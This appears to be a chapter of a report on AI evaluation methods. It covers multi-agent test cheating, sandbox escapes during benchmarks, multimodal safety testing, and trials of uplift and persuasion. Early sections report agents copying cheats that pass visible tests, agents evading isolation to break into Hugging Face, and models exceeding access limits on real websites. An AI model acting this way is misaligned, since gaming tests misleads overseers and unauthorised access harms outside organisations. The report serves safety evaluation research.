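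Some of the cheating had little to do with teams. In the first round, before any agent had written in the record, 33% of team agents cheated because one sentence in their instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. If Vaid had only compared teams with individuals, the effect of the sentence would have looked like an effect of teamwork.

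To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. That comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments on the record, because after the first round nobody assigned agents at random to have cheating neighbours. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not persist in the networks.

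The network result comes from gpt-5.6-luna alone, so it is uncertain how far it applies to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

A team can also do worse than its members without any agent cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which no agent had bad intentions but important checks didn't happen. Either one agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating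 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients, including the one missed case, at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

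Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. In the teams, a project manager had split the work among eight coders. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across models from 24 points to 4.

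The size of that drop is somewhat uncertain. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts after learning how well each program had performed, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. The behaviours were also not randomly assigned. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

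The experiments on remedies support the explanation more firmly. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

Together, the two studies show why testers cannot calculate a team's behaviour from tests of one agent. If 16 agents each cheat 7% of the time and work independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. But if that cheat then appears in a shared record as accepted, the 7% rate no longer applies to the agents that read it. Testers cannot apply a standard correction either, because the gap varies by task. The model with the 59-point gap on the sepsis task had a gap of only 3 points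 on the news recommender, the smallest of the five.

A gang could run the voice model in a similar way, with thousands of copies reading and adding to a shared log of the cover stories that worked. A test of one copy with an empty log would measure only the first call of the campaign, which would probably be the least effective.

### Tests that supplied the opportunity

The computers, instructions and network connections in a test are affordances too, and several incidents in 2026 happened because a test included more of them than its designers realized.

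In July, OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what its models could do. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

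Several features of the setting contributed to the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. They also had a lot of computing power to keep trying. Many already had the answer they were supposed to find, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

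As in the example with tools and computing power, the result depended on the combination. A persistent model working alone on an impossible task might have just used up its budget. OpenAI set out to test individual agents but ended up observing a large group, whose members together achieved things that none had managed separately.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests by an outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs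 and affected real people and organisations.

How to interpret a model's behaviour depends partly on what it was told about its surroundings. If it attacks a real company after being told that everything is simulated, it may be willing to attack real companies, or it may have thought the company was part of the simulation. The institute's exercise with Astra suggests that such wording matters a great deal, since clearer instructions about internet access made attacks on outside targets rare.

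Developers may not know which affordances their tests provided. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other cases from tests and everyday work inside the company. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

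### Realism and containment

The obvious response is to disconnect the tests from the internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and the AI Security Institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Disconnecting a test from the internet protects outsiders who never agreed to take part, but it makes the test less like the conditions the model will work in. A simulated website contains only the forms, fees and faults that its builder thought of. Claude's improper form submission came to light because the form existed, and a tester building a simulated internet might never have included one. The model may also recognize that a simulation is a test.

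Realistic test conditions also matter when measuring capability. An agent tested without internet access cannot look up a recent software flaw or download a program, so its score may understate what a product that allows both can do. Anyone who uses such a score to decide on safeguards should treat it as a result for the agent without internet access.

Testers can give up less by using recorded copies of real websites, allowing connections only to an approved list, or requiring a person to approve any action that cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an attempt to break out of a test before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. With such a monitor, testers can still count how often a model tries to escape, but they learn less about how far it would have gone because the run stops at the first serious attempt.

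Evaluators could sensibly test the voice model on a private telephone exchange that connects only to volunteers and to dummy accounts at a cooperating bank. The model could respond to real hesitation and real security questions, and no call could reach anyone who had not agreed to take part. The volunteers would know they were in a study, though, and might be more suspicious than people who receive an unexpected call at home.

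## What must be tested in images, audio and video?

A model that refuses a typed request may accept the same request when someone speaks it over background noise or puts it in a picture. Evaluators therefore have to choose which forms of input and output to test. An input can contain any of 15 combinations of text, images, audio and video (2⁴ − 1, because at least one must be present). Outputs have the same 15 combinations, so a model that handled every combination would have 15 × 15 = 225 pairs of input and output.

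Most models support fewer combinations. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepts any combination of text, images, audio and video and produces any combination of text, audio and images, which makes 15 × 7 = 105 pairs of input and output combinations. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Live 1*, a newer voice model accepts and produces only text and audio, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 pairs.

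Inputs and outputs need separate tests because they carry different risks. When a model processes an input, it may recognise something it should not disclose, such as a stranger's identity, or fail to recognise that a request is harmful. The content it generates can cause harm directly, as a cloned voice can.

### Choosing pairs by risk

A provider can start by tracing how each harm would reach its victim. In telephone fraud, the gang gives the model a script, a recording of the victim's grandson, or both, and the victim hears a voice. Three of the nine input-output pairs match this case: text to audio, audio to audio, and text with audio to audio. Pairs with text output matter less here, unless the model also writes the message with the bank details.

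The provider can then send one small set of harmful requests through every pair the product supports, in case the weak spot is somewhere nobody expected. With 100 requests, this takes 900 runs for a model like GPT-Live-1 and 10,500 for one like GPT-4o, which is feasible if a program scores the responses. Human testers who can listen, look and improvise are scarcer, so they should concentrate on pairs where the possible harm is severe or the model did badly in the first round.

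Even within one of the 225 pairs, the result can depend on whether a picture is a photograph, a drawing or an image of typed words, and on whether a recording is clean or noisy.

### Images

A model that takes in images might name a private person from a snapshot or work out where she lives from a photo of a street corner, which a text-only model cannot do. OpenAI included both risks among the topics it gave to more than 100 outside red-teamers, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Recognising places also has harmless uses, such as identifying a landmark in a holiday photo, so a good test counts needless refusals as well as improper answers.

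Some harm arises only when an image and a text are combined. A photograph of a neighbour's front door is harmless, and so is the question "How would I open this quietly?" from someone locked out of a shed. A filter that checks the two separately may pass both. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, replaces the image with a blank one, or the audio with silence, to see whether the filter's verdict changes. If the harm depends on the picture and the filter still flags the request with a blank image, it is responding only to the words. The benchmark also tests for false alarms, using harmless requests worded like known attacks.

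OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images. The model was generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, except on hate, where it did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

When a model also produces images, someone may need only an ordinary photograph of a clothed person to make a sexual image of her without her consent. OpenAI (2025) warned of new risks when it replaced its separate image generator with one built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on the written request, the uploaded image and the finished image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, describes an additional check that analyzes the upload and the request together and is meant to catch malicious edits.

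OpenAI tested this product, including its filters, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. One of its two new models showed an unsafe image in 1.09% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% of prompts, 10.4% led to a safe image and 0.52% led to an unsafe one. These percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which the new model showed one unsafe image and Images 2.0 showed four. That difference could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown for any category.

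The test also indicates how much the product depends on its filters. Only 21 of the 193 sexual prompts produced an image a user would have seen, and one of those 21 was unsafe. But for hate, the new model produced a safe image 87.7% of the time and the filters blocked only 11.9%. A blocked prompt doesn't show what the model would have drawn without the filters.

The card has no separate category for sexual images made without consent. Some may fall under "sexual", but the card puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in "other", along with religious satire and attempts to get around the safeguards. The rate of unsafe images in that mixed category was 1.64%, which is a poor measure of how well the product protects a particular person whose photograph someone has uploaded.

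### Voices

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to speak in the user's voice without being asked. This has no real counterpart in text, because a chatbot that picks up a user's phrases does not impersonate anyone.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use a few preset voices created with actors. The model could still drift from these voices, so OpenAI also built a separate program that monitors the output and ends the conversation if the voice drifts. OpenAI reports that this program caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" in internal tests, and that about 4% of its alarms in English were false.

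OpenAI had red-teamers try scams, impersonation and childlike voices with its 2026 voice models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, with no safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the models followed company policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default. The card gives no success rates for these attempts and does not report how well the models could clone a voice if someone retrained them.

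A voice also carries information about the speaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, unless the recording names them, while still letting it recognise famous quotations. The model refused in 98% of the cases where it should have, up from 83% in an early version, and answered in 83% of the cases where it should have, up from 70%.

Guesses about a speaker are harder to handle, because some are reasonable and others are not. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to describe an accent cautiously but refuse to judge intelligence, religion or anything else that a voice cannot establish. GPT-4o responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%, but still got about one response in six wrong. A gang could use a voice model that made such guesses to pick out people who sounded old and confused.

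Models may also work less well for speakers with some accents. OpenAI found that GPT-4o scored slightly lower with 27 varied English voices than with three preset ones on four tests of knowledge and common sense. The difference was not significant, and the model's safety behaviour did not vary with the voice. However, the test used only English. It also used speech that a program generated from voice samples, so it did not cover hesitant speech over a poor phone line.

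The model's own accent matters too. Red-teamers heard GPT-4o speak languages other than English with a non-native accent, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about some languages when it launched GPT-Live in 2026. The accent makes the product worse for people who speak those languages, but it also makes an impostor easier to spot. A fraud test run only in English could therefore overstate the danger in countries where the model has an accent, while a test in a poorly supported language could understate it elsewhere.

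### Video

A video can deceive even when every frame in it is harmless. Someone could join two real clips so that a man who was hitting back appears to throw the first punch. A filter that examines one frame at a time would miss this, so testers need to judge whole clips with their sound. Such a filter would also miss a forbidden instruction that someone spreads over several frames of an input video.

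To test for deceptive video, evaluators could ask a model to show a real politician at an event that never happened. They could identify the politician by name, by description and with an uploaded photograph, and count the clips that viewers mistake for real footage. They should also check whether labels of origin survive when a file is cropped, compressed or re-recorded. OpenAI, for example, marks its generated images with metadata and an invisible watermark.

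Published tests are harder to find for video than for images or voice. The eight latest entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include a voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, and an image model, ChatGPT Images 2.6, but no video model. GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing in ChatGPT. If the developer in the fraud example added a moving face to its voice model, it would have to redo the fraud tests, because a daughter who doubts a voice alone may believe it when she also sees a face speaking.

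### Turning text tests into speech and pictures

Most existing safety tests are in text, so developers convert them to other modalities. Weidinger and colleagues recommended this in 2023 as one practical way to fill gaps in testing those modalities. They also recommended transcribing outputs so that text-based methods can score them.

OpenAI did both for GPT-4o. A text-to-speech program read the written questions aloud, GPT-4o answered in speech, and OpenAI scored a transcript of the answer, except in tests such as voice cloning where the sound itself mattered. This gave it a large stock of spoken tests quickly, but OpenAI lists several weaknesses:

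- Equations, computer code and text that depends on its layout are awkward or impossible to read aloud.
- If the speech program misreads a question, the error looks like the model's.
- Synthetic speech may lack the intonation, background noise and interruptions of real conversation.
- A transcript leaves out sound effects, noises and changes of voice in the answer.

The last weakness is serious for fraud because a transcript of "Grandma, it's me, I need help" is the same whether the model speaks in a preset voice or in the grandson's.

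Testers can convert text to pictures by drawing the words as an image or by generating a scene that depicts them. The second method often changes the meaning. *Omni-SafetyBench*, which tests models on harmful requests in many forms, used two other AI models to check generated images and videos against the original phrases. In the first round, 80.6% of images and 73.5% of videos passed. Missing objects caused 42.7% of the failures, and most of the others involved the wrong object or an abstract idea that was hard to depict. The team regenerated the failures and had people review the 96 that still did not pass. Without such checks, a model might appear safe only because the conversion had removed the harmful part of the request.

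The researchers also created spoken versions with background noise. At first, a transcription program's output matched the original words for 95.2% of these, so the researchers adjusted the noise until all of them matched. This keeps the requests comparable, but it excludes noise bad enough to make a model get the words wrong.

By 2026, OpenAI had supplemented converted text with real speech. For GPT-Live, it took recordings from users who had agreed to share them and built tests around cases that Advanced Voice Mode, its earlier voice product, had handled poorly. It also wrote difficult prompts from its safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech. The table compares the two kinds of test, with 1 as the best possible score:

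| Topic | Real recordings: earlier model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: earlier model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

For emotional reliance, the synthetic test shows a large improvement, while the real recordings show a small decline that is not statistically significant. A developer with only the synthetic test would have concluded that the problem was largely solved. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations often being longer and more ambiguous, and to users persisting.

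Choosing real recordings that the earlier model got wrong favours any new model, because the selection doesn't target the new model's own mistakes. The card also describes transcribing the audio before generating the response, so it is unclear whether GPT-Live received audio or text. If it received only text, the test left out how the users spoke.

### Severe risks in other modalities

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's text abilities for severe risks from hacking, biological threats and autonomous action, and only persuasion had a separate test in speech. The GPT-4o System Card acknowledges that most of the severe-risk tests, along with the assessments by outside organisations, focused on text and vision.

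Testing only in text is a reasonable shortcut for measuring knowledge, because a model that cannot explain in writing how to grow a pathogen is unlikely to be able to explain it aloud. It is a poor shortcut for measuring refusals, since a model may reveal information in speech that it withholds in writing. It also fails for skills that exist only in sound, such as voice imitation.

OpenAI still relies on text models for much of its assurance that its voice models are safe. GPT-Live can hand harder questions to a more capable model, whose safeguards then apply. OpenAI's safety advisers decided that GPT-Live without this help could not plausibly reach the company's "High" level for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not run the self-improvement tests because GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. For cybersecurity, it also notes that GPT-Live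 cannot run code and has little access to tools itself. Relying on the more capable model's safeguards assumes that GPT-Live passes each request on faithfully. Testers should check whether warning signs in a spoken request are lost in the handoff, for example when the voice model turns an agitated demand into a neutral technical question.

Testing of image models has changed more. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Images 2.5 its existing biology and cybersecurity questions and told it to generate a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, but graders marked only the answer. Neither of the two new models reached the High threshold in either field, though OpenAI applied biological safeguards as a precaution. Unlike earlier text tests, this one can detect knowledge that the model can express only by drawing. But it still treats the picture only as a way to write an answer. A clear diagram of laboratory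 equipment might help someone who could not follow written instructions, and testing that would require having people work from such diagrams.

### The same request in several forms

To test whether the form of a request changes a model's answer, researchers have to keep the meaning fixed. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Omni-SafetyBench*, testing 11 models on 972 harmful requests, each in 24 versions that ranged from plain text to a video with speech over noise.

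A model may fail to help only because it could not understand a noisy recording, so the researchers also asked a separate, harmless question about what each input contained. They then calculated the harmful share among the inputs that the model understood:

harmful rate = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs

Suppose the voice model understands 60 of 100 noisy requests and helps with 15 of those 60. It helps with 15% of all requests, but 25% of the ones it understands. The 25% rate is a better estimate of how often the model would help if its speech recognition improved.

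All 11 models gave harmful answers more often when sound and pictures came together than when a request used a single modality:

| Model | One modality | Text plus one other | Text, sound and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The three Gemini models look about equally safe when tested on a single modality, and their differences appear only when modalities are combined. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse on combinations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a provider cannot assume that a new version will match the old one's results.

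The models also differed in which inputs they handled worst. Seven of the 11 did worst on some mixture of text, sound and pictures, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on speech over background noise with accompanying text, where its harmful rate was 50.8%. OpenAI had also noticed anecdotally that noise, echoes and interruptions, which all occur in telephone calls, seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safety behaviour.

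Pan and colleagues also combine harmful answers and refusals into a safety score, but some of the published scores do not match their formula. Applying the formula to Gemini 3 Pro's average rates on sound and pictures gives about 0.64, but the paper reports 0.75. The rates of harmful answers are therefore the better figures to use, though they depend on judgements by five language models. The models' majority verdict on harmfulness agreed with people's in 89.6% of a sample of 500 answers.

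The same team tested whether safety training in one modality carries over to others. They took MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model with weak safeguards, and trained separate copies on different sets of safety examples. The harmful rates were:

| Safety training added | Text | Picture of words, with text | Speech, with text | Picture and speech, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
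| Text examples | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Image and text examples | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Training on text cut the rate of harmful responses by 63% for text, but only by 46% for speech and 35% for pictures of words. Training on images with text helped much more, even for speech, although it included no audio, possibly because the model learned to judge the meaning of a request in more than one form. The experiment used a single model that started out unsafe, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

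OpenAI's results for GPT-4o are more encouraging. The model gave unsafe answers in 5% of typed tests and 7% of spoken ones, and OpenAI concluded that its text training had carried over well to speech. But the spoken tests used synthetic speech without images, so they left out the conditions in which Pan and colleagues found the largest gaps.

Converted tests also usually miss tone of voice. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) tested 520 harmful requests as text, as neutral speech, and in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices at three strengths each. This produced 8,320 recordings in which only the delivery of each request changes. An evaluation of the voice model could borrow this design, since a fraudster may well sound frightened on purpose.

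Safety can also mean offering help. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four assistants the same account of a quarrel that ended in an injury, either typed or as a recording by one of ten speakers. Each assistant answered 30 times in each setting. When the account was typed, every answer advised medical care. In the companies' voice apps, the number that did so fell to 25 of 30 each for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok.

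Shorter spoken answers explain only some of this. Grok's typical answer shrank from 388 words to 42, but GPT's stayed almost the same length and still left out the advice nine times. Speech alone doesn't explain it either, because all four assistants gave the advice 30 times out of 30 when the researchers sent the audio account through the developers' programming interfaces. But those interfaces ran different models from the apps, and Claude's received a transcript with measurements of the voice instead of the sound. The study therefore shows that a text result can be wrong for a voice app, but it doesn't show whether the model, the app's instructions or the modality was responsible. It also used only one story, and a drop from 30 to 25 in a single assistant is just small enough that it could be chance.

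### Easy questions that models get wrong

A model has to see what is in a picture before it can judge whether the picture is dangerous, and models still make mistakes that few people would make. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for such mistakes with 544 easy questions in text and images. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

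The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a group, the five averaged 86%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%.

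Repetition alone explains part of the drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. But users also encounter these errors over repeated use, and someone who has watched a model read nine signs correctly will probably trust it with the tenth.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involve pictures. But giving models more time to reason also helped far less with images than with text, which points to vision as the weakness, because longer reasoning does little to help a model that has misread a sign.

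The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. For each original question, at least one of five models had to answer wrongly at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept the questions where a failure would look absurd. The exam also doesn't test speech or image generation. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

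A model can look safer than it is because it perceives images poorly. If it cannot read a harmful instruction in a blurred photograph, it will not follow it, and a test that only counts harmful answers will score this as a success. A later version with better perception may read the same instruction and follow it. Developers should therefore repeat their image and audio safety tests whenever perception improves, even if they have not changed the safety training.

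## How are effects on people and society measured?

An effect is the difference between what happens with a model and what would have happened without it. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 people who get a call from the cloned voice lose money to fraud within a month. Some of the 60 would have lost money anyway, to a human caller or a fake website, so this figure doesn't show how much harm the voice did.

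Nobody can observe the same person in the same month both with and without the call, so researchers compare groups of people instead. Suppose only 1% of the people the gang did not call lost money that month. The gap is 5 percentage points, but a gang picks people who are old, isolated or recently bereaved, and perhaps 4% of them would have fallen for some other fraud. The 5 points then split into two parts:

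(6% − 4%) + (4% − 1%) = 2% + 3%

The first part is the effect of the cloned voice. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the groups even without the voice. Real data never contain the 4%, so nobody can simply subtract the bias.

A randomised controlled trial removes this bias by assigning the treatment at random. Any differences between the two groups before the experiment starts are then due to chance, and they tend to shrink as the groups get larger. An uplift study supports a causal claim only if it has a randomly assigned comparison group.

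### Keeping the comparison clean

A trial can produce an unfair comparison even when people are randomly assigned to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields, lists several ways AI trials go wrong. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, teammates may share what a chatbot told them, and the developer may update the model during the trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, adds that ordinary search engines now include AI-generated answers, so even a control group that follows the rules may get some help from AI.

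Contamination of the control group makes a model's effect look smaller than it is. If a model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, the trial will measure a difference of only 15 points.

Researchers also have to decide what "without the model" means. In an invented example, the cloned voice persuades 12% of volunteers to read out a dummy security code, a human actor persuades 10%, and an older voice program persuades 9%. The effect is 12 percentage points compared with no call, 2 points compared with the actor, and 3 points compared with the older program. A developer deciding whether to release the model should care most about the last two comparisons, since gangs already have people and older software. But comparing success rates per call ignores that a gang can afford many more calls if it doesn't have to pay callers.

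### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also serve harmful ends. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

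Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The models therefore made no detectable difference to the main outcome, although they did better than experts on many written biology tests.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change in a success rate from p₀ to p₁:

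n ≈ 8 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 6.6% and p₁ = 22%, n is about 79, close to the size of the real groups. A trial of this size can therefore reliably detect an effect only if the models more than triple the completion rate.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with the models did better on four of five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that they chose after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. On one task, among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without. If the models had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but above the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and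 Guidelines* recommends for new causal claims.

Computer-based studies can give different results from laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 novices written questions and computer-based tasks. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, according to a summary by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. This study and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used different tasks and people, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer who had run only the computer-based study would probably have expected far more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

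Gupta and colleagues report a pre-release study of a model at Amazon, in which novices wrote plans and experts graded them without knowing who had used the model. They confirmed material uplift in only the radiological domain, out of four. To measure how much the model helped with writing a plan from scratch, they randomly assigned which novices had it from the start. To measure how much it helped with improving an existing plan, they had one group write plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so the extra day could account for part of any improvement.

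### Changing political opinions

Persuasion is easier to study at scale, because a conversation takes minutes and the outcome is an answer to a survey. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

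The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10.5 points, 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The trial also tested what makes a model persuasive, by randomly varying the model and its instructions:

- **Size:** Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
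- **Later training:** Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.
- **Instructions:** Telling a model to use facts and evidence gave an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.
- **Personal information:** Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points.

Some of these results matter for release decisions. The persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9 when the researchers used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, matching a version of GPT-4o. So developers can't assume that only the largest models need persuasion tests. Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, down from 78% with other instructions.

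False claims do not seem to explain why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, predicted persuasion better.

These figures measure the effects of conversations that people were paid to start. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee, and most chose to stay. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. If only 1% of a population talks to the model, an average effect of 10 points among those people becomes 0.1 points across the whole population.

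The models in the trial date from May 2025 or earlier, and the title of a later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), indicates a stronger result. The trial also differs from the voice model's case in both medium and outcome. A ten-point change of opinion about housing policy is a poor guide to how many people would send money to a caller who sounds like their grandson.

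### Four weeks with a chatbot's voice

Some effects build up slowly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

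After adjusting for how long people talked, the researchers found slightly better outcomes with both voices than with text. People who used a voice were less lonely (by 0.04 for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 4), less dependent and less prone to compulsive use. These advantages shrank among people who talked for longer. At high levels of use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text.

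The adjustment for time makes the result harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, so the voice probably led them to talk longer. If longer conversations are harmful, part of the engaging voice's harm comes from the extra minutes, and the adjustment removes that part. A developer who wants to know how adding a voice affects users also needs the unadjusted comparison between the assigned groups.

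The trial also can't isolate the effect of the voice's sound, because the two voices had different instructions, which changed what they said as well as how they said it. For example, the engaging voice ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable in about 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text.

Two other findings from the trial need more caution because they don't rest on randomized comparisons. First, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. Heavy use may cause loneliness, but becoming lonely may also lead people to use a chatbot more. Second, average loneliness across all the groups fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

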